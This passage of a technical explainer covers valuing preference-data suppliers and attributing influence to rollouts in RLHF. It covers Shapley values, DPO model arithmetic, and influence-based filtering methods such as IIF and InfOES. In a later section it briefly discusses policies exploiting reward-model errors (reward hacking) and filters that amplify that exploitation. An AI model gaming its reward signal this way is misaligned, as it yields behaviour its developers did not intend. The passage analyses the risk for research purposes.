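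- *Additivity*: if performance is the sum of two scores, a supplier's value is the sum of its values under each.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) brought the idea to machine learning as Data Shapley in *What is your data worth?*. They list only the last three conditions and claim that leave-one-out violates them, but it meets all three and fails only efficiency. Scaling up the leave-one-out effects to total 8 would restore efficiency, but it would break additivity and give C 4.8 of the 8 units.

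Ghorbani and Zou also valued whole sources of data, in this case 22 British health centres whose patient records were used to train a model to predict colon cancer. The Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative. A payment scheme that satisfied efficiency would then have to either charge Nottingham or pay the other centres more than the whole improvement was worth.

A supplier can also cheat by submitting the same data twice under different names. If A does this in our example and the copy adds nothing, A's two entries together get 3.17 instead of 2.67, and B's value falls to 2.08. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) recommends alternatives such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight. A's Banzhaf value is 2.75 with or without the copy. But Banzhaf values don't add up to the total improvement. If the developer divides a fixed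 budget in proportion to them, copying still raises A's share from 33 to 37 per cent.

### One training run for every subset

With n suppliers, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each requires a training run. Three suppliers need 7 runs, nine need 511, and twenty need more than a million. Treating every preference pair as a separate supplier is therefore infeasible.

Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number of runs by sampling random orders. They add the data in each order one source at a time, retrain after each addition, and average each source's gains across the orders. Once the model scores nearly as well as one trained on the full dataset, they stop and count the remaining gains in that order as zero. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) proposes further approximations. Sampling helps a lot with small models, but 100 random orders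 of twenty suppliers could still require nearly 2,000 fine-tuning runs.

### Adding up separately trained models

Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann (2025), in *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning*, need only one training run per supplier. They use the closed form behind DPO. If π₀ is the starting model, πᵢ is the best policy for supplier i's labels alone and rᵢ is the reward that those labels imply, then

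log πᵢ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) = rᵢ(x, y)/β + a constant for the prompt

Now suppose the developer trains on the suppliers one after another and uses each finished policy as the reference model for the next stage. Every stage multiplies the probabilities by its own factor, exp(rᵢ/β), so the order of the stages doesn't matter. For any subset S, the result is

log π_S(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + Σᵢ [ log πᵢ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ] + a constant for the prompt

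where i runs over the suppliers in S. As in the DPO margin, the constant cancels. For example, suppose the starting model refuses the bank request half the time, so its log-odds of refusing are 0. If training on A's labels alone raises the log-odds to 1 and training on C's raises them to 0.5, the formula gives 1.5 for both together, a refusal rate of 82 per cent. Nobody has to train that model. Combining models' predictions in this way is known as *language model arithmetic*.

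The derivation assumes that every stage of training reaches the exact optimum, which doesn't happen in practice. It also replaces ordinary DPO, which pools all the pairs in one dataset, with training in sequence. The difference matters most when the suppliers' data overlap. Suppose A and B provide identical labels, 65.5 per cent of which favour a list over plain prose. Pooled training gives lists a bonus of 0.64, just as either dataset would alone. Training in sequence adds the bonus twice, for a total of 1.28, which corresponds to labels that favour lists 78 per cent of the time. At the optimum, the method therefore counts duplicated evidence twice. The overlap lowers the suppliers' values only if the larger bonus no longer improves performance much.

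### How close the shortcut comes

In the first version of the paper, Tamine and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of four parts of UltraFeedback. They combined the trained models and had each combination write responses to 128 prompts. A later version avoids generating text this way because the formula applies to complete responses, not to the next word. Finding the correct probability of the next word would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation.

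The later version instead has the starting model write 16 candidate responses to each prompt. For every subset of suppliers, a reward model scores the candidate to which the formula gives the highest probability. This makes it easy to evaluate all 512 subsets of nine suppliers, but a supplier gets no credit for teaching the model to write something better than the 16 candidates.

The team checked the formula on four small models, mostly using IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. For groups of three, six and nine suppliers, they trained real models in sequence and measured how strongly each model favoured the better response in 512 held-out pairs. The formula's errors were at most twice as large as the differences between repeated runs that varied only in their random seed, and so were the effects of changing the order of the suppliers. A smaller set of DPO experiments gave similar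 results.

Tamine and colleagues also compared sequential with pooled training on their smallest model. The differences were 1.20 times the variation between repeated runs for three suppliers and 1.43 times for nine. The sequentially trained and pooled models disagreed about which response was better in 1.3 to 3.0 per cent of pairs. These results are reassuring, but the suppliers were parts of UltraFeedback with different origins, not near-duplicates. Training was also short, at most three epochs per supplier, and in short runs the updates roughly add up whether or not the data are pooled.

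These checks covered only three of the 502 subsets with at least two suppliers. A Shapley value also depends on differences between subsets, and these may be smaller than the errors. A more direct test would compare the final values with those from models trained on every subset. With four suppliers this would take only 15 training runs, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

### Can PPO or GRPO use the same shortcut?

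In principle, a developer could train one reward model and one PPO policy per supplier and then combine the policies. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that PPO's usual objective leads to the same closed form. The combined policy would represent one trained on the sum of the reward models, not one trained on a single reward model fitted to all the labels.

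The larger problem is that a PPO policy learns only from responses it has sampled. Suppose A's labels reward refusing the bank request, and C's labels reward offering legal ways to get money after a refusal. A policy trained for C alone rarely refuses, so it rarely samples such an offer and learns little about it. A policy trained for both would start to refuse, sample the offer more often and learn to make it. Adding up the separate policies would miss much of this gain. DPO doesn't have this problem because its responses are fixed in advance.

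Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experimental test in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They trained separate PPO policies for different rewards, combined the policies' next-word predictions and compared the result with a policy trained by PPO on the combined reward. The combination generally earned higher rewards than the trained policy when balancing the quality and faithfulness of summaries, but it earned lower rewards when balancing harmlessness and humour. Both results count against using the shortcut for valuation, because v(S) would be wrong even if the combination performed better than the trained policy.

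Shi and colleagues also used weights that add up to 1, so their combinations were averages of the policies. The Shapley calculation instead adds each supplier's full effect. For nine suppliers, it adds nine log-probabilities and subtracts the starting model's log-probability eight times, so more error can accumulate.

GRPO doesn't fit the formula even at its optimum. Suppose A's reward model scores one response 3 points above another, while C's scores it 1 point below. With the two reward models added together, the first response leads by 2 points. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in groups of two, the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the other −1. We can work out the effect from Vojnovic and Yun's analysis if the starting model gives each response 50 per cent and β is 0.04, the default in a common library:

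| Training reward | Final probability of the first response |
|---|---|
| A's reward model | 98% |
| C's reward model | 2% |
| Sum of the two reward models | 98% |
| No joint training, separate policies combined by the formula | 50% |

GRPO's drift penalty also has a different gradient from the usual one. Vojnovic and Yun show that changing the penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation would restore the RLHF form. The sampling problem would remain, so training on the subsets, or on a sample of them, is still safer for both GRPO and PPO.

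### What should count as performance?

The Shapley value also depends on how the developer measures improvement. In our example, squaring every improvement or taking its square root doesn't change how the combinations of data rank, but it does change the payments.

| Measure of improvement | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Squared | 30.2% | 30.2% | 39.6% |
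| Square root | 34.4% | 34.4% | 31.3% |

Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that such choices are often equally defensible. They tested this on individual records in ordinary prediction tasks. In a credit dataset, changing how the calculation treats very small subsets could move the median record's payout by about five times the average payout. They also show that a dishonest developer could, with little extra computing, search for a measure that favours a particular supplier. Leave-one-out effects have an advantage here because rescaling the score never changes their ranking.

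The developer has the same kind of choice with a reward model, and could use its average score or convert each score into the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to the starting model's. A lead of 4 points gives a probability of 98 per cent, and a lead of 8 gives almost 100. The 8-point lead therefore counts for much more if the developer uses the average score, but only slightly more if the developer uses the probability.

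The choice of reward model also affects how credit is divided. If the model was trained on the suppliers' own pairs, the largest supplier has the most influence on the standard that determines everyone's payment. An independent reward model can still share a supplier's biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models often prefer jargon when people don't, so a supplier whose labelers like jargon could be paid for making the chatbot worse. Tamine and colleagues got broadly consistent values from three reward models. But under one of them, UltraRM, which came from the same project as the UltraFeedback data, two of the nine suppliers stood out from the rest.

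Human judgements would be a better basis for payment. They are usually too expensive to collect for hundreds of models, but the fixed candidates make them more practical. With 512 prompts and 16 candidates each, people would rate 8,192 responses once, and the developer could reuse the ratings for every subset.

The developer must still decide how to weigh different goals. In the first version of the experiment by Tamine and colleagues, a supplier called Evol-Instruct had a positive value for helpfulness and the most negative value for harmlessness. Because of additivity, its overall value is the weighted sum of the two, so the weights determine whether it deserves any payment. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and Heymann, 2025) provides a way to measure how much the values shift as such weights change. The suppliers could use it to see how much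 the choice of weights matters, but they should agree on the weights before anyone calculates the payments.

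## How much did one sampled response contribute to the update made from it?

Preference labels affect a PPO or GRPO policy only through the rewards they lead to, while the policy's own responses update it directly. The easiest way to score these responses is to consider only the update made from them, which Hu and colleagues call *local attribution*.

### One round as a fixed dataset

Within a round, PPO makes several passes over the same batch of rollouts, called the *buffer*. During these passes, training resembles supervised learning on a fixed set of examples. Hu and colleagues ask how much each item in the buffer contributed to the policy's change over the round. They leave out the item's effect on later rollouts.

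In this method, a *record* is one time step or one prompt-and-response pair. The record for a time step contains the situation, the action, the reward, the action's log-probability, the value function's prediction and the estimated advantage. Because the advantage is part of the record, the method treats it as fixed. With GRPO, the score would therefore leave out the effect that responses in a group have on one another's advantages.

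The score is TracIn, restricted to one round:

score of record i = Σₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇Lᵢ(θₜ)

The sum runs over the steps that used the record, f is the target function, and Lᵢ is the record's part of PPO's clipped objective. PPO maximises this objective, so a positive score means that training on the record tended to raise f. The formula leaves out the learning rate, which doesn't affect the ranking if it stays constant during the round.

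Hu and colleagues use two target functions. One is the log-probability of a particular action in a particular situation. For the chatbot, this would show which responses in the round made it more likely to refuse the bank request. The other stands in for the expected return, which is too noisy to use directly:

f(θ) = average over the buffer of Â(s, a) log π_θ(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and Â is the estimated advantage. An evaluation would normally need fresh rollouts, but the buffer already contains rollouts from the policy at the start of the round, so Hu and colleagues reuse the buffer as the validation set.

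### Agreement with the rest of the batch

Since PPO's probability ratios are all 1 at the start of a round, the gradient of record i's objective is then simply

gᵢ = Âᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The gradient of the return target is the average of the same quantities over all n records, ḡ = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n. The score therefore reduces to

score of record i = gᵢ · ḡ

A record gets a positive score if it moves the policy in roughly the same direction as the whole batch does. When Hu and colleagues use the scores to filter data, they use the ghost dot-product to calculate only this start-of-round version. This avoids an extra training pass but misses any change in a record's influence during the round.

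The scores add up to n times the squared length of ḡ. For a small step on the whole batch, the target rises in proportion to this total, so each record's score divided by the total is its share of the rise.

Suppose the chatbot's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of refusing the bank request, and it refuses 70 per cent of the time. Refusing gets a reward of 1 and complying gets 0. The value function should predict 0.7, which gives refusals an advantage of 0.3 and compliance −0.7. But in a batch of ten responses, seven of them refusals, it predicts 1.7 for one refusal, which gives that refusal an advantage of −0.7.

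| Record | Number | Estimated advantage | Gradient | Score | Share of the gain, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 5% |
| Refusal with the wrong advantage | 1 | −0.7 | −0.21 | −0.038 | −12% |
| Compliance | 3 | −0.7 | 0.49 | 0.088 | 27% |

The average gradient is 0.18. Dropping the record with the negative score raises it to 0.22, so the policy learns more quickly to refuse. Each compliant response contains a plan for the robbery but still gets a high score, because training made that response less likely. The score measures the effect of training on a response with the advantage it was given, and does not directly measure how good the response was.

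### Records with the wrong advantage

The table helps explain why so many of the most harmful records in FrozenLake had advantages of the wrong sign. A record's score is proportional to its advantage, so reversing the advantage reverses the score, apart from the record's small effect on the average. The finding therefore suggests the rest of the batch was mostly right. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in MiniGrid, another navigation task, where some of the most harmful records rewarded the program for moving away from its goal.

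Hu and colleagues also tested whether a developer could look for wrong advantages without using gradients. They estimated the true advantages from repeated visits to the same situation in the buffer, then dropped records whose stored advantage had the opposite sign. In FrozenLake, which has few possible situations, this worked about as well as filtering by influence score. In MiniGrid it did no better than ordinary PPO and sometimes worse, probably because each situation came up too rarely for a good estimate. A chatbot would have the same problem, since it rarely writes the same response twice.

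When the target is an action, the scores can be used to trace how a behaviour develops. Hu and colleagues studied how a program in a driving simulation learned to slow down when close behind another car. In early rounds, the most helpful records were the ones where slowing down had a positive advantage or some other action had a negative one, whatever the traffic situation. Later, the most helpful records came mainly from situations that resembled the target, with a car just ahead. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and the ranking was largely noise. The same three phases appeared in a second control task. If chatbots learn similarly, refusals of unrelated requests would help teach them to refuse the bank request early in training, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

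### Dropping records before each update

Hu and colleagues tested the scores directly in four control tasks. For each of many rounds, they removed the records with negative scores, repeated the round from the same starting policy and compared the returns. Removing these records usually improved the policy, while removing a similar number at random usually made it worse.

*Iterative influence-based filtering* (IIF) applies this in every round. It samples a buffer, scores the records, drops some of those with negative scores and updates the policy on the rest. Across six control tasks, IIF matched the best performance of ordinary PPO in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds and 29 to 72 per cent less computing time. Its final returns were also higher in almost every task. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so the gains didn't come just from training on less data.

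Hu and colleagues chose the share of negative records to drop separately for each task, and their main results use the best setting. This was half in three tasks, an eighth in two, and a sixteenth in the hardest. In LunarLander, where a program lands a spacecraft, dropping an eighth of the negative records reduced the number of rounds needed by 28 per cent on average over a range of performance levels, but dropping all of them reduced it by only 9 per cent. One likely reason is that the effects of records don't simply add up, so records with slightly negative scores may be useful once the worst ones are gone.

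### Making a language model less toxic

For language models, Hu and colleagues adapt the return target so that it emphasises the reward model's judgement of the finished response over the drift penalty on each token:

f(θ) = average over the buffer of Â_last(x, y) log π_θ(y | x)

Here log π_θ(y | x) is the log-probability of the whole response, and Â_last is the advantage at its last token, which receives the reward model's score. The original target weights each token by its own advantage. In the experiment, filtering with the original target improved the policy quickly at first but ended at the level of ordinary PPO, while filtering with the sequence-level target did better for most of training.

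The experiment trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open language model, to continue web text without becoming toxic. Each round used 256 prompts of 10 to 15 tokens, with continuations of 30 tokens. The reward came from a toxicity detector, so the experiment used no preference pairs and no specially trained reward model. IIF dropped the responses with negative scores, about half of the data. This cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, including 2 seconds to compute the scores. IIF matched ordinary PPO in a third of the rounds and about a sixth of the time. It reached a higher final reward in about a quarter of the time ordinary PPO took for its whole run.

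This fourfold saving depends on short responses. Sampling the continuations took less than 2 seconds per round and updating the policy took 86 seconds, so dropping half the data nearly halved the time per round. In the mathematics experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where sampling long responses took about nine times as long as computing gradients, halving the gradient work would save only 5 per cent of the total time. When responses are long, filtering saves much time only if it reduces the number of rounds.

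### Eight prompts that represent a goal

IIF measures whether a response agrees with the rest of its batch, but a developer may care about one goal while training on a mixture of prompts. InfOES, introduced by Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, takes the target gradient from a separate validation set of eight prompts, chosen to represent either harmlessness or helpfulness. In each round, the current policy answers these prompts, choosing the most probable token at every step to reduce noise. The target again weights the log-probability of each answer by its advantage. InfOES then drops the 15 per cent of training responses with the lowest scores.

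The team trained TinyLlama-1.1B and Alpaca-7B with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO that, like GRPO, has no value function. They used three sets of prompts and tested both goals, which gave 36 comparisons with ordinary training. InfOES got the higher test reward in 34 of them, and it matched the best result of ordinary training in about 20 per cent fewer steps. Most of the differences in reward were small, and the team reported no error bars.

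The time saved was smaller than the number of steps suggests. For one setting, Gong and colleagues report that total training time fell 11 per cent, from 414 to 367 minutes. (The listed times for sampling, scoring and updating add up to 337 minutes, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Sampling took 331 of the original 414 minutes, which limits how much time dropping responses can save in each round.

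The gains were largest on a mixture of prompts that included mathematics and programming. This fits the examples that the team examined, all scored for harmlessness:

- A wrong answer to a mathematics problem scored −0.46. It had nothing to do with the goal.
- A user asked how to humiliate someone with a joke, and the policy replied with advice about kindness and respect. The reward model gave this reply a low reward of −1.02, and the influence score was −0.53.
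- A user asked which car parts to steal, and the policy gave suggestions. The reward model gave this reply −4.38, and the influence score was +0.50.

In the last two cases, the method identifies a good response that was misjudged and keeps a bad one that was correctly penalized. The first case is more ambiguous, because dropping mathematics problems helps if harmlessness is the only goal, but the developer presumably included them for a reason.

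Gong and colleagues also tested the ranking by training on different quarters of the responses. The table gives the test rewards, where higher is better.

| Training data | TinyLlama-1.1B | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.08 | −2.21 |
| Quarter with the lowest scores | −4.49 | −2.53 |
| Random quarter | −2.04 | −1.29 |
| Quarter with the highest scores | −1.76 | −0.82 |

Training on the lowest-scoring quarter made both models worse than no training, which is good evidence that the scores identify harmful updates. The scores are less effective at finding the best data. A random quarter achieved 79 per cent of the highest-scoring quarter's improvement for TinyLlama and 66 per cent for Alpaca.

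In these comparisons, the same reward model provided the training rewards, the validation advantages and the test scores. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, it scored 72 per cent on safety but only 46 per cent on difficult chat comparisons, where guessing would get 50 per cent. An independent judgement would therefore be valuable. The main text mentions an evaluation by humans and AI, but the appendix reports only judgements by GPT-4.

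GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts in each comparison. With TinyLlama trained on Anthropic's prompts, GPT-4 preferred InfOES to random selection 38 times, called 40 ties and preferred random selection 22 times. On safety prompts from a different source, InfOES had 32 wins, 52 ties and 16 losses. These comparisons support the ranking because random selection used the same amount of data. But GPT-4 compared InfOES only with other ways of selecting data, so the claim that InfOES beats ordinary training on all the data depends on the reward model.

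### When the same errors enter the score and the target

Both methods use estimated advantages on both sides of the dot product. If some advantages are wrong, a target calculated from them may be wrong too, so it's unclear whether we can trust it to identify the bad records.

Hu and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that individual records are noisy but the average over the batch is reasonably robust. The target also closely matches PPO's objective, so if PPO's update improves the policy, the average gradient must point in a useful direction. Filtering then removes records whose gradients oppose that direction. In their conference slides, they describe this as purifying the learning signal.

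If a randomly chosen fraction q of the advantages have the wrong sign, the expected average gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2q. With 20 per cent wrong signs, 60 per cent of the gradient remains, and with 40 per cent wrong signs, 20 per cent remains. Below 50 per cent, the direction is unchanged, so averaging over a large enough batch can still recover it. At 50 per cent the expected gradient is zero, and above that its direction reverses.

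The results on the control tasks support the reply. The rewards in these tasks are exact, so the errors come from the value function and from chance, and Hu and colleagues measured the improvement by running new episodes. They also report an exception in one round of the driving task, when both the average gradient and the influence scores were unreliable. Ordinary PPO made the policy worse in that round, and filtering by influence score lowered the return further.

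*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* tests the averaging argument more directly, with deliberately corrupted feedback. Its method, DTV, also compares each item's gradient with the batch average and drops every item with a negative score. The paper explicitly assumes that most gradients in a batch together give a useful direction. In MiniGrid, DTV learned faster than the paper's re-run of IIF. In another experiment, the team corrupted 20 or 40 per cent of the pairs used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO, then measured how often the model favoured the better response in clean test pairs.

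| Corrupted pairs | No filtering | Comparison with the batch average | Comparison with the average of the *other* pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| 20% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 44.1% | 52.0% |

The last column corrects a flaw in comparing an item with an average that includes it. We can split the score into two parts:

gᵢ · ḡ = (1/n) gᵢ · gᵢ + (1/n) Σ gᵢ · gⱼ, where the sum runs over every other item j

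The first part is never negative, so an item with a large gradient can keep a positive score even if it opposes the rest of the batch. The paper calls this *self-protection*. The effect can be large because gradients with millions of entries are usually nearly orthogonal. In a batch of 256 with gradients of equal length, an item whose average cosine similarity with the others is 0.004 contributes as much to its own score as all the others combined. In the experiments, the first part made up most of the score. Leaving the item out of the average removed this protection, which helped most when 40 per cent of the pairs were corrupt.

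The correction didn't always help. When the team trained a small model on school mathematics with GRPO, including the item in the average worked slightly better. In the same experiment with clean rewards, dropping 5 per cent of the responses at random raised accuracy from 48 to 52 per cent, while dropping 10 per cent at random lowered it to 45 per cent. Some improvement after filtering may therefore be due to luck, so it is essential to compare filtering with random removal.

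### When most of the batch is wrong in the same way

The corrupted items were always a minority in these tests, and the reply fails when the reward model makes the same mistake throughout the batch. In the example with ten responses, suppose the reward model scores compliance above refusal, so that every advantage in the table changes sign. Each gradient and the average gradient then change sign too, so their product, which is the record's score, stays exactly the same. The filter still drops the same refusal, but that refusal now has an advantage of +0.7 and is the only record that trains the chatbot to refuse, so dropping it makes the chatbot learn to comply faster.

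A more realistic error affects only part of the reward. If the reward model adds a bonus b for jargon, the average gradient over a large batch approaches

gradient of the true expected reward + b × gradient of the expected amount of jargon

Sampling more responses reduces the noise but does not remove the second term, so a larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. The second term then helps responses that train the policy to use jargon and hurts plain responses.

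There are good reasons to expect such errors in RLHF. Min and colleagues point out that human feedback can be biased as well as noisy, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found, for example, that reward models favor jargon. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, add that a fixed reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Training also pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. PPO's updates then look effective by the available measure, and a filter that strengthens them also strengthens the exploitation of the reward model's errors.

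Separate validation prompts, as in InfOES, don't solve this problem if the same reward model judges the answers. They protect against irrelevant training data, as long as they fit the goal. Gong and colleagues replaced some of the eight validation prompts with prompts from the general mixture. The test reward fell from 2.92 with none replaced to 2.60 with two and 2.36 with four. Ordinary training reached 2.41. The experiment didn't change the reward model, so it doesn't show how a biased one would affect the results.

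The toxicity experiment is somewhat better evidence. Hu and colleagues tested the trained model on 400 comments from a different dataset and scored its continuations with a different toxicity detector. IIF still did better than ordinary PPO, so the gain didn't come just from exploiting the first detector. But both detectors could miss the same kinds of toxic text, and low toxicity doesn't mean that the continuations make sense.

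### Targets that don't depend on the reward model

The circularity comes from using the return as the target. Other targets, such as the log-probability of an action, avoid it because they contain no reward or advantage. If we ask which responses made the chatbot more likely to refuse the bank request, a biased reward model doesn't bias the target. The reward model can still train the chatbot wrongly, but the scores would help to find the responses through which it did so, provided the developer knows which behaviour to look for.

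Before each PPO update, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* computes the cross-entropy gradient that would make the current policy more likely to write reference answers that people prefer. It then drops the rollouts whose gradients point the other way and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. A wrong advantage can still reverse a rollout's gradient, but it no longer affects the target gradient.

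The paper tests this on reasoning problems with known answers. Across the five models and three datasets in its main results, the share of exactly correct answers was 3 to 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO. Checking answers against known solutions avoids evaluating a model with the same reward model that trained it. The comparison slightly favours the filtered version, because it uses reference answers during reinforcement learning and PPO doesn't use them at that stage. The target also favours responses that resemble the references, so it may penalise a correct solution that takes a different approach. *GradAlign* (2026) also relies on a trusted validation set, but uses it to choose prompts.

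For open-ended conversation, where there is no single correct answer, people could rate the responses to the validation prompts, though none of these experiments tried this. InfOES needs eight responses per round, so 100 rounds would require 800 ratings, far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons that Anthropic collected for its reward models. The developer would also need to estimate the policy's usual rating on each prompt to turn the ratings into advantages, and training would have to wait for the ratings.

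## How far does a response's influence carry into later rounds?

A record can look harmful within its own round and still help in the long run. Liu and colleagues found examples in LunarLander, where deleting certain moves that steadied the spacecraft seemed to improve the policy over one round but made it worse over several. They also found records that looked helpful in one round but did harm over several. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

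*Non-local attribution* estimates a rollout's effect on a policy several rounds later. Unlike local attribution, it requires specifying what happens to the later rollouts.

### Keeping the later rollouts or sampling new ones

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a workshop paper by four of the RL-IF researchers, holds the later rollouts fixed. Its *replay leave-one-out* effect is the change in the target when we delete one rollout and train the altered policy on everything else that the original run sampled. This turns several rounds of reinforcement learning into a fixed dataset, so we can apply methods that trace supervised training step by step. The paper reports a strong correlation between its scores and the effects of real deletions under this rule. Its target uses rollouts from a later, better policy.

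Liu and colleagues let the altered policy sample its own rollouts in later rounds. They call the resulting effect RL-LOO:

RL-LOO(z) = f(θ_T) − f(θ_T without z)

Here z is one use of a sample in one minibatch, θ_T holds the parameters after the final round, and f is Hu and colleagues' surrogate for expected return. Liu and colleagues calculate f from the final policy's rollouts. If the advantages are exact, the gradient of f at θ_T equals the gradient of the true expected return, so for a small change in the parameters, RL-LOO approximates the return the policy would lose without z.

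The replay effect can be zero even when an early item changes the final model. Rege proves this with a learner that has one parameter, θ, and trains for two rounds. After the update on the first item, θ is 0; without that update, it would be −1. In round two, the learner receives the number 1 with probability σ(γθ) and otherwise 0, and this number becomes the final value of θ. If γ is 2, the chance of a 1 is 50 per cent with the first update and 12 per cent without it, so the first item raises the final value by 0.38 on average. The replay effect is zero because replay keeps the round-two number fixed.

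If γ is 0, the true effect is zero, and the original runs look the same as before. Rege shows that even replay results for every possible continuation can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the later data respond to a change in the learner.

In RLHF, the developer knows the policy's probabilities, which are part of this information. Rege proves that these probabilities and records of the original training process are enough in principle, as long as the learner affects later data only through its choice of responses. We can weight each possible continuation by how much more likely the altered policy would have made it. In practice, the weights soon become extreme. If the altered policy is 1 per cent more likely to produce each of 1,000 later responses, the combined weight is about 21,000. The condition also fails if the updated policy changes which prompts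 users send, or if the developer keeps collecting preference labels on its responses, as Anthropic did.

Small updates bring the replay and resampled effects closer together. For a two-action learner whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, Rege shows that the gap between the average replay effect and the resampled effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The effects themselves shrink only in proportion to the learning rate, so replay approximates the resampled effect well when the learning rate is small. Rege's example in which the two effects have opposite signs uses a learning rate above 1.

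In intermediate definitions, the altered policy affects sampling for a few rounds, and later data follow the original policy's probabilities. Rege bounds the resulting error with a sum over the omitted rounds. Each term is the product of three factors: how much of the parameter difference remains, how strongly sampling responds to it, and how much the final result depends on what the policy samples.

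### Following a deletion from round to round

RL-IF estimates RL-LOO without retraining. Until the end of the round that used z, the rollouts stay the same and the method works like SGD-influence, with the PPO loss as ℓ. Deleting z first changes the parameters by δ, which is proportional to z's gradient. Each remaining update then multiplies δ by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss on that minibatch.

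In later rounds, the difference affects training in two ways. Let φ be the parameters at the start of the round, which determine the rollouts, and θ the parameters that training is updating. Averaged over possible rollouts x, an update is

θ_new = θ − η Σₓ P(x | φ) ∇ℓ(x, θ)

A small change in θ carries through with the factor I − ηH, as before. A small change in φ alters the probabilities P. To differentiate them, we replace ∇P with P ∇log P, the step that also produced the policy gradient. The two parts together give the recursion for update j of a later round:

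δⱼ ≈ (I − ηHⱼ) δⱼ₋₁ + Bⱼ δ₀, where Bⱼ = −η E[∇ℓ(x, θ) ∇log P(x | φ)ᵀ]

Liu and colleagues call the first term the *optimisation effect* and the second the *sampling effect*. The sampling effect uses δ₀, the difference at the start of the round, because that was when the policy sampled the rollouts. At the end of training, the score is

score of z ≈ −∇f(θ_T) · δ_T

If no updates follow the one that used z, this reduces to a dot product of gradients, as in local attribution.

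For a control task, the implementation replaces ∇log P with the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability, which ignores how the policy affects the situations it reaches. In RLHF with single replies, the prompts usually don't depend on the policy, so the log-probability of the whole response would be enough.

As with SGD-influence, one backward pass gives all the scores. The curvature term requires a Hessian-vector product at each update, while the sampling term needs only dot products.

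### One parameter over five rounds

In the earlier example, the chatbot refuses the bank request 70 per cent of the time. With accurate advantages, a sampled refusal raises the log-odds of refusing by 0.09 times the learning rate, and a sampled plan for the robbery raises them by 0.49 times the learning rate. If we delete a rollout that helped the chatbot learn to refuse, the altered policy complies slightly more often in the next round. Since compliance produces the larger push towards refusing, the altered policy partly catches up with the original.

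The refusal rate changes by 0.21 per unit of log-odds. With a learning rate of 0.6 and one update per round, the sampling term is therefore

0.6 × 0.21 × (0.09 − 0.49) ≈ −0.05

Suppose the optimisation effect alone multiplies the difference by 0.8 in each round. After five rounds, 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the original difference remains. If including the sampling effect lowers the factor to 0.75, only 24 per cent remains. Leaving out the sampling effect would then overstate the deleted rollout's influence after five rounds by 38 per cent.

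The sampling effect can also increase the difference. For example, deleting a rare correct response makes the policy less likely to sample another one to learn from.

### Can we leave out the sampling effect?

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling effect over H later rounds. Let Aₜ be the matrix by which all of round t's updates multiply a difference when we count only the optimisation effect, and Cₜ the matrix that also includes sampling. The gap between the product of the C matrices and the product of the A matrices is at most

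(e^α H^α − 1) × ‖A₁‖ × … × ‖A_H‖, where α = G √L η₀ / (1 − η₀Λ)²

‖Aₜ‖ is the largest factor by which Aₜ can stretch a difference. G bounds the gradients of the loss, Λ bounds its curvature, and L bounds the average squared length of ∇log P. η₀ is the learning rate in the first of the later rounds multiplied by the number of updates in a round. The theorem requires η₀Λ < 1. It also assumes that the learning rate falls to half of that first round's value in the second later round, a third of it in the third, and so on.

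For five rounds, the bracket is about 0.30 if α is 0.1 and 12.6 if α is 1. The bound is uninformative when α is 1, because it allows a sampling effect more than twelve times the largest possible optimisation effect. Even 0.30 doesn't guarantee that every score is accurate to within 30 per cent, because the optimisation effect for a particular sample may be much smaller than the maximum used in the bound.

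The falling learning rate matters a great deal over longer runs. With a constant rate, the same proof gives (1 + α)^H − 1. When α is 0.1, this is 0.61 after five rounds and 116 after fifty, whereas the falling rate gives 0.63 after fifty.

Measurements suggest that the theorem often doesn't apply. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the largest curvature was about 2,400 and the learning rate was 0.0001. Training passed over each batch of rollouts 20 times, so each round had at least 20 updates and η₀Λ was at least 4.8. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but the training on Ant used Adam. The justification for leaving out the sampling effect therefore has to come from experiments.

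PPO's probability ratio may also help keep the sampling effect small. When the altered policy trains on an old rollout, the ratio weights that rollout by how much more or less likely the altered policy is to produce it. If the prompts and advantages stay the same, the average update then equals the one that new rollouts would give, apart from the effects of clipping and the drift penalty. The curvature of the PPO loss already includes this reweighting. In the chatbot example, the reweighting contributes a curvature of 0.084, which at a learning rate of 0.6 lowers the factor by 0.05, the same amount as the sampling term.

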